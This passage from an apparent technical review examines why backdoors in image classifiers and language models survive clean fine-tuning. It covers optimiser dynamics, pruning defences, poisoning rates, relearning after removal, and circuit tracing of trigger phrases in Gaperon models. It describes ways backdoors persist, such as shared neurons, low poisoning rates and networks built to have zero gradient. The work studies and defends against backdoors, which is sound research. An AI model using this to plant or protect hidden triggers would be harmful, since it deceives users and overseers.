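These results may not carry over to backdoors. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest entries, so it could stay above 0.99 even if the entries for a few triggered inputs changed a lot. Those are the entries that would change if a silent trigger unit began to fire on clean inputs during training.

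### How far an update spreads

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on another. They divided the change in prediction at the second input by the change at the first. They call a network locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and falls gradually as the inputs become less alike.

He and Su compared ReLU networks with linear networks of the same size on two synthetic datasets. The correlation between the ratio and the distance between two points was −0.97 and −0.92 in the ReLU networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 in the linear networks. A step on one point therefore mostly affected nearby points in the ReLU networks, while in the linear networks it could strongly affect distant ones.

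For a ReLU network with two layers and random weights, they derived an approximate formula for the ratio:

ratio ≈ (*x* · *x*′ + 1) / (‖*x*‖² + 1) × (share of the neurons active on *x* that are also active on *x*′)

If *x*′ is the same picture as *x* with a small sticker added, the first factor is close to 1. If the sticker leaves most neurons unchanged, the second factor is also close to 1. Under this formula, a clean training step should then change the triggered prediction almost as much as the clean one. Local elasticity therefore gives no general reason to expect backdoors to survive. It would protect a backdoor only if the trigger changed which neurons are active across much of the network.

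Training might make an update on one picture affect similar pictures more than others. He and Su found that these effects measured similarity better with trained weights than with random ones, and *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that an update on a picture of a cat changes the predictions for other cats much more than for dogs. In a backdoored classifier, the effect on a triggered picture would depend on which class's pictures it resembles inside the network. Suppose the later layers represent a stop sign with a sticker much as they represent a speed-limit sign. Training on clean speed-limit signs would then change its prediction the most, pushing it further towards the attacker's label.

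### When the model has little left to learn

The kernel formula also suggests that triggered behaviour could survive clean training even without dormant components. The change in the triggered output is proportional to *L*′(*x*), the slope of the loss on the clean input. If the model already behaves well on clean inputs, that slope is close to zero and clean training hardly changes any weights, including shared ones. In the two-unit network, the gradient on *v*₁ becomes zero once the clean output reaches 1.5, even though *v*₁ affects the output on both clean and triggered inputs.

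For a language model, this slope is proportional to one minus the correct token's probability, as are the updates in reinforcement learning. All else being equal, a step on a token with a probability of 0.99 has about a fiftieth of the effect of a step on one with a probability of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this factor as the source of the "energy and direction" of the change in the model's confidence.

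If the kernel stays constant during repeated training on one clean example, the total change in the triggered output equals the total change in the clean output multiplied by He and Su's ratio, with its sign kept. So if training hardly changes a model's clean answers, it will hardly change the triggered answers either, unless the ratio is very large.

If gradient locality explains why a backdoor survives, its dedicated components should stay unchanged however much clean training changes ordinary behaviour. Under the low-loss explanation, a backdoor that runs on shared components should survive training on familiar material but weaken when the model has to learn something new. One way to test the low-loss explanation is to retrain a backdoored model to talk like a pirate on clean prompts, because the loss starts high.

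In reinforcement learning, the gradient can vanish even when the model is doing badly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the size of the average gradient for a single prompt:

size of gradient ≤ 6 × (length of answer) × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Here γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. As in the GRPO example, the gradient is close to zero when all the likely answers get similar scores, whether good or bad. The limit is loose for long answers. A 100-token answer multiplies the right-hand side by 600, so the limit guarantees a tiny gradient only when the scores are almost identical.

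Razin and colleagues then tested for the effect with GPT-2 and T5-base, two early language models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many prompts were low but barely varied, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, because its gradient need not vanish unless the loss is near its minimum. The low-loss explanation should therefore apply more widely to reinforcement learning on clean prompts than to supervised training. Razin and colleagues did not study backdoors, so their work supports the mechanism but does not show that it explains why backdoors survive.

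Individual examples can also have large gradients when the average loss is low. Ordinary text is unpredictable, so even an excellent language model often gives the actual next word a probability well below 1. The gradients from these examples largely cancel over time, but how far the weights move in the meantime depends on the optimiser.

### What Adam does to small gradients

In plain gradient descent, a gradient that is 10,000 times smaller produces a step that is 10,000 times smaller. Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, removes most of this difference. For each parameter it keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares. It then changes the parameter by:

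−α · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, *m* equals the gradient and √*v* equals its size, so the size cancels almost completely. The table compares the two methods at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Constant gradient | Step in plain gradient descent | Step in Adam |
|---|---|---|
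| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00099 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a serious problem for the looser form of gradient locality, which relies on gradients that are only "close to 0". When the GELU trigger unit rests at −4, the gradient on *v*₂ is tiny compared with the one on *v*₁, but if both gradients are steady, Adam moves the two weights almost equally far. It raises *v*₁ and makes *v*₂ more negative. On the triggered input these changes almost cancel, so the output stays about the same and the backdoor keeps its strength. Plain gradient descent would have left *v*₂ almost unchanged, so the change in *v*₁ would have weakened the backdoor.

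But small gradients are often not steady. If a parameter's gradients are pure noise, positive as often as negative, *m* stays small compared with √*v*, so Adam takes smaller steps, and these mostly cancel. After 10,000 steps, a steady gradient moves a parameter by 10,000 times the learning rate, while pure noise typically moves it by about 100 times the learning rate. Kingma and Ba call *m*/√*v* a signal-to-noise ratio, and *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) finds that Adam's effective step shrinks when noise dominates. Whether Adam disturbs a nearly silent component therefore depends mainly on whether clean examples keep pushing it in the same direction.

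Suppose a ReLU trigger unit stays off for thousands of steps and then fires on one clean input. By then, Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square have decayed to almost nothing, so the new gradient determines nearly all of both. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, the first step moves a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate, the most Adam allows. The running average of the gradient, *m*, then fades slowly and keeps pushing the weight in the same direction. In total, one such false alarm moves the weight by about 32 times the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, as long as it is well above ε. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, that is only 0.0006, so disabling a backdoor would usually take many false alarms.

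Adam also complicates the low-loss explanation. It takes steps of the same size even if every gradient in training is 100 times smaller, so a low loss protects shared weights only if the remaining gradients are mostly noise. Kingma and Ba expect this near an optimum, where the signal-to-noise ratio typically approaches zero. Adam also rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than of each example. As Razin and colleagues point out, a prompt with a tiny gradient therefore still contributes almost nothing to the update if other prompts in the batch have larger gradients.

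Newer optimisers may change this balance. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon, an optimiser that spreads each update more evenly across the directions of a weight matrix, learns rare classes better than Adam. Muon might also amplify weak gradients that reach a hidden component. But the result doesn't apply directly to backdoors, because clean training data includes examples of rare classes but none of the trigger.

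### Weights that shrink without a gradient

Most large language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At every step, AdamW also shrinks each weight by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting λ. This happens even when a weight has no gradient, so the weights of an idle component slowly shrink too.

Weight decay has a negligible effect in typical fine-tuning. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common value for the decay coefficient λ. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, each step removes a fraction 2 × 10⁻⁷ of each weight, and 3,000 steps remove about 0.06%. A signal that passes through ten such layers would lose about 0.6%. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical setting for training language models, which would remove about 0.6% of each weight over the same number of steps.

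*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that a weight under AdamW is a moving average of its past updates over roughly the last 1/(learning rate × λ) steps. An idle weight gets no new updates, so in the fine-tuning run above it would take 5 million steps to shrink to 37% of its original size.

An older form of weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, could erase an idle backdoor much faster. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient like any other. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, explains that weights with large gradients therefore shrink relatively less. An idle weight gets its only gradient from the penalty, which always pushes it towards zero, so Adam takes nearly full-sized steps in that direction. At the same learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.02 would shrink almost to nothing within 3,000 steps, whereas AdamW with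 the same λ can leave it nearly intact.

With longer training or stronger weight decay, AdamW can also make circuits fade. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied small one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. Such networks often show grokking, in which they first memorise the training examples and fail on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly begin to get new ones right. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1, so a weight that received no gradient would lose 95% of its size in 3,000 steps.

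Varma and colleagues explain this as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. Weight decay favours whichever produces the same logits with smaller weights, which they call the more efficient circuit. When the dataset is large, that is the generalising circuit, and it gradually replaces the memorising one. The memorising circuit had been producing wrong answers on sums outside the training set, and these disappeared even though no training example penalised them.

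The theory also predicted that a network could lose an ability if it kept training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned from all 12,769 possible sums and trained them further on small subsets of them. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The general method still worked for every sum in the subset, but memorising so few sums took smaller weights. The strength of the weight decay barely affected the final accuracy.

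Neither circuit was dormant in these experiments, since both helped to produce the right answers on training examples. A dormant backdoor does nothing to lower the clean loss, so weight decay would act on it unopposed. But grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that this suggests their explanation is incomplete. They also note that a realistic model contains many circuits with a range of efficiencies, so they would not expect a single sharp switch from one circuit to another. Their results make it plausible that very long training with strong decay would erode a dormant backdoor, but that a few thousand steps of ordinary fine-tuning would not.

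### A network that gradient descent cannot change

In the cases discussed so far, clean training can affect a triggered behaviour because some parameters have nonzero gradients on both clean and triggered inputs. The hard-threshold theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that a network can have no such parameters. For every network the theorem covers, there is another that gives the same output on every input but has zero gradient for every loss computed from its outputs. This second network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. If the original network has a backdoor, the second has it too, and no number of gradient steps will change it.

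The theorem does not cover weight decay, which acts on the weights directly. Moving any single weight by up to 1.4 leaves the second network's output unchanged, so the kernel between any two inputs is zero. Changing several weights at once can still alter the output, but gradient descent never makes those changes because the gradient is zero.

This is an existence proof, so it tells us little about the networks that training produces. Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and the theorem shows only that at least one of them has no gradient. The smooth units, softmax and normalisation in a modern transformer make a gradient of exactly zero very unlikely to arise by chance. Gradient descent also needs nonzero gradients to learn a backdoor, so it could not have trained one into a network that never had any, and an attacker would have to build such a network deliberately.

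## Neuron activity and pruning in backdoored image classifiers

An attacker can build a network that gradient descent cannot change, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces backdoors that are inactive on clean inputs. The claim that it does was based on the earliest experiments, which used image classifiers and found that backdoors depended on neurons with low activation on clean images. Later work also found backdoors that use neurons activated by clean images, and some of these backdoors survived training on clean data too.

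### Measuring activity and deleting neurons

The usual method starts by running clean and triggered images through the network and recording each neuron's average output on both sets. Neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images but active on triggered ones may serve only the backdoor. The researcher then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with those least active on clean images, and tracks clean accuracy and the trigger success rate. If the success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy stays about the same, the backdoor depended on neurons that the network didn't need to classify clean images.

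A neuron with a low average activation can still be active occasionally. A neuron that outputs 5 on one clean picture in a thousand and zero on the rest averages only 0.005, but it can receive a gradient whenever that picture comes up in training.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such quiet neurons cause the misbehaviour. Before retraining their American traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, they multiplied the weights leading into the three groups of trigger-sensitive neurons. Multiplying them by 100 reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 30.8%, so these neurons help cause the errors.

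Accuracy on clean Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so some of the neurons must have been active on clean signs, either before the change or because of it.

In the digit classifier, the choice of trigger may have made dormancy easier. Gu and colleagues put the trigger in the bottom right corner after checking that this corner is dark in every clean picture, so a detector for bright pixels there never responds to clean pictures.

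### Three networks and three phases of pruning

Liu and colleagues turned the observation about quiet neurons into a defence and tried it on three backdoored networks:

- A face recogniser for 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person.
- A recogniser of spoken digits, which took in sound as a picture of its frequencies, gave an answer one digit too high when it heard a certain noise.
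- A traffic-sign detector put a sign in the wrong category if the sign had a Post-it note on it.

They deleted neurons only in the last convolutional layer, where they expected deletions to have the largest effect. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" means a whole filter and all its outputs across the image.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first deletions changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered pictures activated those neurons. The next deletions removed neurons that only triggered pictures activated, so the trigger success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Later deletions removed neurons that clean pictures activated, and clean accuracy fell.

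The trigger's success rate dropped sharply after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this drop, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%. By then, the trigger's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure is harder to interpret because any wrong category counts as a success, so some of the remaining 35% may be ordinary mistakes.

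These results are good evidence that the backdoors passed through neurons that contributed little to classifying clean pictures. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the network, because a backdoor has to detect the trigger, carry that signal forward and convert it into an output, and blocking any one of these steps stops it. Pruning would give the same results even if the backdoor and ordinary recognition shared all of the earlier layers, which turn pixels into the features that reveal a sticker or a pair of sunglasses.

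### Backdoors on neurons that clean pictures use

To show that a backdoor need not be dormant, Liu and colleagues built versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered pictures activated the same neurons in the last convolutional layer. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, these neurons made up only 3% to 15% of the layer. The face and speech backdoors worked as well as before, and the traffic-sign backdoor worked 90% of the time instead of 99%.

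Pruning was of little use against these networks. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail. In the speech recogniser, reducing trigger success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the ordinary version.

One neuron can serve both behaviours because a ReLU's output has no upper limit, so the network can use how strongly the neuron fires as well as whether it fires. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is fixed at 4 and the score for "speed limit" equals the output of one neuron. If that output is 2 on a clean stop sign and 10 on one with a sticker, the network gives the right answer on the first and the attacker's answer on the second. The neuron fires on both, so no part of this backdoor is dormant on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues add that a trigger could work by suppressing neurons that clean pictures activate.

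### Testing the gradient explanation

The two sets of networks allow a test of the paper's own explanation for why backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. If they survive because their neurons are dormant and receive no gradient, fine-tuning should leave the ordinary backdoors alone and weaken those on shared neurons. Liu and colleagues ran the necessary experiments, with these trigger success rates:

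| Network | Ordinary backdoor, before | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Shared neurons, before | Shared neurons, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% | 78% | 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign network clearly shows the predicted difference. In the face recogniser, fine-tuning removed the ordinary backdoor as completely as the shared one, although it was not expected to affect the ordinary backdoor's neurons. In the speech recogniser, the ordinary backdoor weakened slightly more than the shared one, contrary to the prediction.

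Even the traffic-sign result has another possible explanation. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 82.0% to 87.2% in the network with shared neurons, but only from 84.9% to 85.7% in the ordinary one. The shared network had more left to learn, so clean training probably changed its weights more. The low-loss explanation, that a backdoor survives because the network already does well on clean inputs, would therefore predict the same difference.

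The face recogniser does not fit either explanation easily. Its ordinary backdoor disappeared while clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%, so fine-tuning seemed to have little to correct. But accuracy does not capture every change in the loss, which can keep falling after every answer is right as the network becomes more confident.

Fine-pruning, the defence proposed by Liu and colleagues, first deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network. In the speech network with shared neurons, it reduced the trigger's success rate to 0%, compared with 52% after fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can alter the backdoor in such a network because clean inputs activate its neurons, and that pruning removes only neurons that play no part in the backdoor. If so, pruning first should have made no difference. It may have helped by damaging ordinary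 recognition, which raised the loss and gave fine-tuning more to repair.

### The same backdoor with different training settings

The networks with shared neurons were built deliberately, so they left open whether ordinary backdoor training generally produces quiet neurons. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, returned to the sunglasses backdoor to find out. They pointed out that the evidence in *Fine-Pruning*, which Garg had co-written, came from networks trained with a single set of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. They varied the learning rate, batch size, initial weights, optimiser and data preparation.

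With some of these settings, the neurons that responded to the sunglasses also responded to faces without them. Fine-pruning had removed the original backdoor completely, but it lowered this one's success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%. The trigger and the task were the same, so whether the backdoor neurons stayed dormant on faces without sunglasses depended on how the network was trained.

Veldanda and Garg searched for settings that broke the assumption and gave the most effective attacks, so their result shows that backdoored networks don't always have quiet neurons, but not how often they do. They also tested fine-pruning on eight other backdoored networks, and it brought trigger success below 20% in only one. Trigger success fell from 99.9% to 99.62% for a backdoor that needed a yellow triangle and a red square together, and from 99.82% to 99.69% for one triggered by a plain Post-it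 note. This small comparison shows no sign that a backdoor with a more complex trigger is easier to remove.

The gradient explanation also does not account for the survival of the sunglasses backdoor. Its neurons were active on clean faces, so they could receive gradients during the fine-tuning that followed the pruning. The backdoor still worked nearly every time after fine-tuning, so dormancy cannot have protected it.

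### What later measurements kept and what they dropped

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) takes the assumption of dormancy from *Fine-Pruning* and describes backdoor neurons as having outputs close to 0 on clean pictures. It uses this assumption to explain why disturbing neurons causes more errors in a backdoored network than in a clean one: the disturbance can switch the backdoor on without its trigger.

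Measurements on a wider range of backdoors support a weaker claim. *UNIT* (2024) selected the neurons responsible for the backdoor in networks attacked in 11 different ways, and found that they were much more active on 1,000 triggered pictures than on 1,000 clean ones. In a network without a backdoor, activity on the two sets was indistinguishable. But a neuron that is far more active with the trigger can still be active without it, in which case it receives gradients in clean training.

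Activity also doesn't show whether ordinary behaviour needs a neuron. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured this need directly. They deleted each filter of a backdoored network in turn and calculated two numbers:

clean loss change = (loss on clean pictures without the filter) − (loss on clean pictures with it)

backdoor loss change = (loss on triggered pictures without the filter) − (loss on triggered pictures with it)

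For triggered pictures, the loss measures the distance from the attacker's label, so a positive change means that the filter helps the backdoor. A dedicated filter would have a positive backdoor loss change and a clean loss change near zero. Li and colleagues found dedicated filters in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with six kinds of backdoor, but they also found filters for which both changes were positive. These filters, which they call hybrid filters, are shared components in the strict sense.

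Li and colleagues still assume a separation within each hybrid filter, with some weights for the backdoor and others for ordinary recognition, but they do not test this. Even if it is true, clean pictures that activate the filter can produce gradients for all its weights. Their method may also miss some filters that serve both purposes, because deleting one filter at a time has little effect if another can do the same job.

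### How the amount of poisoned data matters

Experiments that varied the poisoning rate most directly challenge the idea that separation protects a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger and a label chosen by the attacker. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, then fine-tuned them on a small set of clean images.

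Min and colleagues treat the network as two parts. A feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. A linear classifier then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. The researchers compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only the classifier.

Both methods worked well when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned. Training the classifier alone then brought trigger success below 5% for every backdoor. At poisoning rates of 5% or less, both methods mostly failed. With a BadNets checkerboard patch in 1% of the images, trigger success was still 99.83% after fine-tuning the whole network.

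To see what had changed, Min and colleagues plotted the features of clean and triggered pictures for a backdoor whose trigger is a cartoon cat blended faintly into the picture. The triggered pictures formed their own cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%, but at 1% they were mixed in with clean pictures of the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the trigger to produce.

Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed backdoors when the backdoor and clean features looked separate, and mostly failed when they looked tangled. This is the opposite of what the simple version of the gradient explanation predicts, which is that clean training should change a tangled backdoor but not one with its own separate features.

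The classifier's arithmetic helps to explain why tangled features can protect a backdoor. If a triggered picture has exactly the same features as a clean picture of the target class, the classifier must give them the same scores, whatever its weights are. It cannot unlearn the backdoor without also getting the target class wrong. A training step on a clean picture *x* with features φ(*x*) changes the score of class *c* on a triggered picture *x*′ by:

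−η · (*p* − *q*) · ⟨φ(*x*), φ(*x*′)⟩

Here *p* is the network's probability for class *c* on the clean picture, and *q* is 1 if *c* is the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the clean picture belongs to the target class, *p* − *q* is negative for that class, so the training step raises the target's score on any triggered picture with similar features, which reinforces the backdoor through shared components.

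The removal of backdoors with separate features is harder to explain. If their features had been exactly zero on clean pictures, the classifier weights applied to them would have received no gradient. Yet training the classifier weights alone was enough to stop the backdoor. Either the features were not zero on clean pictures, or changes in the other weights outweighed them, as in the two-unit network whose ordinary weight grew until the triggered output was harmless. The first explanation is possible because features that form a separate cluster on a plot do not necessarily use a separate set of neurons.

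High poisoning rates may also help explain why the early researchers saw dedicated neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, triggered samples made up about 9% of the speech data and half of the traffic-sign data, and the attackers put sunglasses on about 14% of the people in the face data. With so many triggered examples, a network may benefit more from representing the trigger as a separate feature. The traffic-sign backdoor doesn't fit the rest of the pattern, though, because it survived clean fine-tuning despite having the highest poisoning rate. It also had no single target class for its triggered images to imitate.

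### Retraining under a new classifier

If tangled features protect a backdoor, forcing the features to change should weaken it. Min and colleagues tried this by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones. They then either fine-tuned the whole network or froze the random classifier and trained only the feature extractor. The table gives trigger success rates in percent at a poisoning rate of 1%. SSBA uses an almost invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture, and the label-consistent backdoor uses poisoned pictures with correct labels.

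| Backdoor | No defence | Train classifier only | Fine-tune whole network | Reset classifier, fine-tune whole network | Reset and freeze classifier, train extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet patch | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 |
| Blended picture | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 |
| SSBA | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 |
| Label-consistent | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 |

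A random classifier gets most pictures wrong, so the loss starts high and clean training has a lot to correct. If the classifier can learn too, it can adapt to the old features, and the extractor need not change much. Freezing the classifier means that only the extractor can change to reduce the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning left the BadNet backdoor almost intact, but fine-tuning with a frozen random classifier cut the backdoor's success rate to 3.18% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

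This fits the low-loss explanation better than the gradient one. Clean pictures could affect the backdoor, but it had survived because the loss on them was too low to change the extractor much. However, a low success rate does not prove that training changed the detector. Neurons that recognise the patch might still push the features in the direction that used to indicate the attacker's class, while the new classifier no longer associates that direction with that class.

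The same treatment often failed on a dataset of German traffic signs. Across 16 combinations of backdoor and poisoning rate, average trigger success fell only from 82.13% to 43.87%, and one blended backdoor still worked 96.10% of the time. Some backdoors also grew stronger again as retraining continued, although the data contained no triggers. Min and colleagues conclude that the network was gradually recovering its old backdoor features, which would mean some of the mechanism remained.

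Their own method, Feature Shift Tuning, trains the classifier with a penalty for resembling the old one, proportional to the inner product of the new and old classifier weights. It also fixes the overall size of the new weights to stop them growing without limit. On CIFAR-10, trigger success fell to an average of 0.52% over 19 combinations, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

### How far to trust the plots

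The statement that features are tangled at low poisoning rates rests largely on plots made with t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. It gives each pair of points an affinity, which is high for near neighbours, and then arranges the points on the page so that their affinities there match the original ones as closely as possible. The affinity of point *j* to point *i* depends on the squared distance *d*ᵢⱼ² between them:

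affinity = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σ²) / (sum of the same expression over all the other points)

The scale σ depends on how crowded the neighbourhood of point *i* is. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the affinity and the plot stay the same. For example, if points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both gives distances of about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters are now almost indistinguishable in the data, but t-SNE still draws them as far apart as before.

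*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. The separate cluster at a poisoning rate of 10% might therefore be less separate than it looks. The paper also shows that adding a single point at the centre of data with two clear clusters can turn the plot into a shapeless cloud, so triggered pictures that look tangled at 1% might be easy to tell apart in the original features.

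Bergam and colleagues do not show that this happened in the backdoored networks, and their most extreme examples are artificial. But the plots used to compare poisoning rates covered only one kind of backdoor, which was not the BadNet patch that produced the most striking success rates. A better test would be to measure distances between the original features, or to train a simple classifier to tell triggered pictures from clean ones of the target class. The trigger success rates do not depend on the plots, so the finding that fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates holds even if tangled features are not the reason.

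### Backdoors that return after pruning

A low trigger success rate can mean that a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tried to distinguish the two by briefly retraining cleaned-up networks on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Five passes through the data restored the backdoors. Feature Shift Tuning had reduced the trigger success rate almost to zero, but retraining brought it back to about 85% on average.

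Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same brief training, so the cleaned-up networks must have kept something useful from their old backdoor. Networks that had been fine-tuned on triggered pictures with correct labels also resisted relearning the backdoor. This fine-tuning activates the backdoor and penalises it, which defences that use only clean pictures do not do directly.

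The recovery was nearly as large, about 82%, after pruning with the method from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor sits in a few dedicated neurons that a defender can find and delete. If pruning had deleted the whole backdoor, the pruned networks should have relearned it about as slowly as clean networks learn it. Either the method missed some of the backdoor's dedicated neurons, or the backdoor also used neurons that the method kept because ordinary recognition needs them.

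## Circuit studies of backdoored language models

Pruning one layer of an image classifier reveals little about how a backdoor uses the rest of the network, but researchers have traced backdoors through language models in more detail. A backdoor circuit needs a detector, a carrier that passes the detector's signal through the layers, and a readout that turns the signal into output. One of these parts may use dedicated components while another uses shared ones, so clean training could change one part of the backdoor and leave another intact.

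Much of the best evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first phase of training on general text. A Gaperon model continues an English text in French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The models also write French when the preceding text is French, so researchers can check whether they use the same components to produce triggered and ordinary French.

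### Patching and ablation on one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "The museum opens at nine and Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The Latin words take up nine tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last of them. To measure how strongly the model leans towards French, researchers take the average logit of a set of French tokens and subtract the average logit of a set of English ones. Activation patching then needs three runs:

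1. Run the model on the prompt and store the output of every component. The logit difference is 5.5.
2. Replace the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with those of common English words and run the model again. The logit difference is −2.4.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one component's output at the last token with its stored value from the first run. Suppose the logit difference rises to 2.5.

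The component's effect is the share of the gap that it restores:

recovery = (2.5 − (−2.4)) / (5.5 − (−2.4)) = 4.9 / 7.9 = 62%

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two values as medians for the 8B model and 62% as the effect of the most influential component found.

Ablation instead leaves the trigger in the prompt and removes one component's contribution, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the French output disappears, the backdoor depended on that head.

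Patching and ablation can give different results for the same circuit. If either of two heads can pass on the signal alone, patching one restores French completely, but ablating one changes nothing. If the circuit needs both heads, patching one restores nothing, but ablating one stops the backdoor.

Neither result shows whether a component is dedicated. For that, researchers have to repeat the measurement on prompts without the trigger.

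### Recognising the trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a Gaperon model first represents the trigger. They compared each real trigger with ten invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word, so that an effect would reflect the trigger and not just the presence of Latin. They patched the residual stream one layer and one token at a time. In most cases, a representation of the trigger formed at its last token, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 24B model it formed in the first four to seven layers, so a deeper network did not need proportionally more layers to recognise the trigger.

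Kulumba and colleagues studied the French trigger in the 8B model more closely and found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the nine trigger tokens into the last one. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When they shuffled the nine tokens, every patched head had an effect close to zero.

Changing the order of whole words mattered much less. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with its words in the original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Completely reversing the words lowered the rate to 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble the tokens of each word and then add up the three words, largely ignoring their order.

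Language models also have to assemble ordinary words from several tokens. If the same heads do this for ordinary text, the detector is at least partly shared, and clean training can change it. But Kulumba and colleagues did not test these heads on ordinary words. The heads' small effects don't show whether the detector is shared either, because each head would also have a small effect in a detector made of many dedicated heads.

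Other backdoors seem to depend more on single heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made one head at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it could no longer select among them. In the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, doing this to a single head lowered trigger success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. This finding need not contradict the Gaperon result, since the models and triggers differed and ablation can have large effects where patching has small ones.

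*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attention heads that shift their attention to the trigger when it appears. Like all heads, they are still somewhat active on clean text, although this activity may not affect the output much.

### Counting the shared heads

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the trigger and ordinary language processing share attention heads by ranking the heads of each Gaperon model twice. The first ranking, for trigger heads, used English passages followed by a real or invented trigger. They measured how much each head's average output with the real trigger raised the probability of a French or German continuation. The second ranking, for ordinary language heads, left out the trigger and compared passages in the target language with the same passages in English.

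They then compared the ten strongest heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share *s* heads, the index is *s* / (20 − *s*), so an index of 0.43 means that the lists share six heads.

| Lists compared | Jaccard index | Shared heads out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
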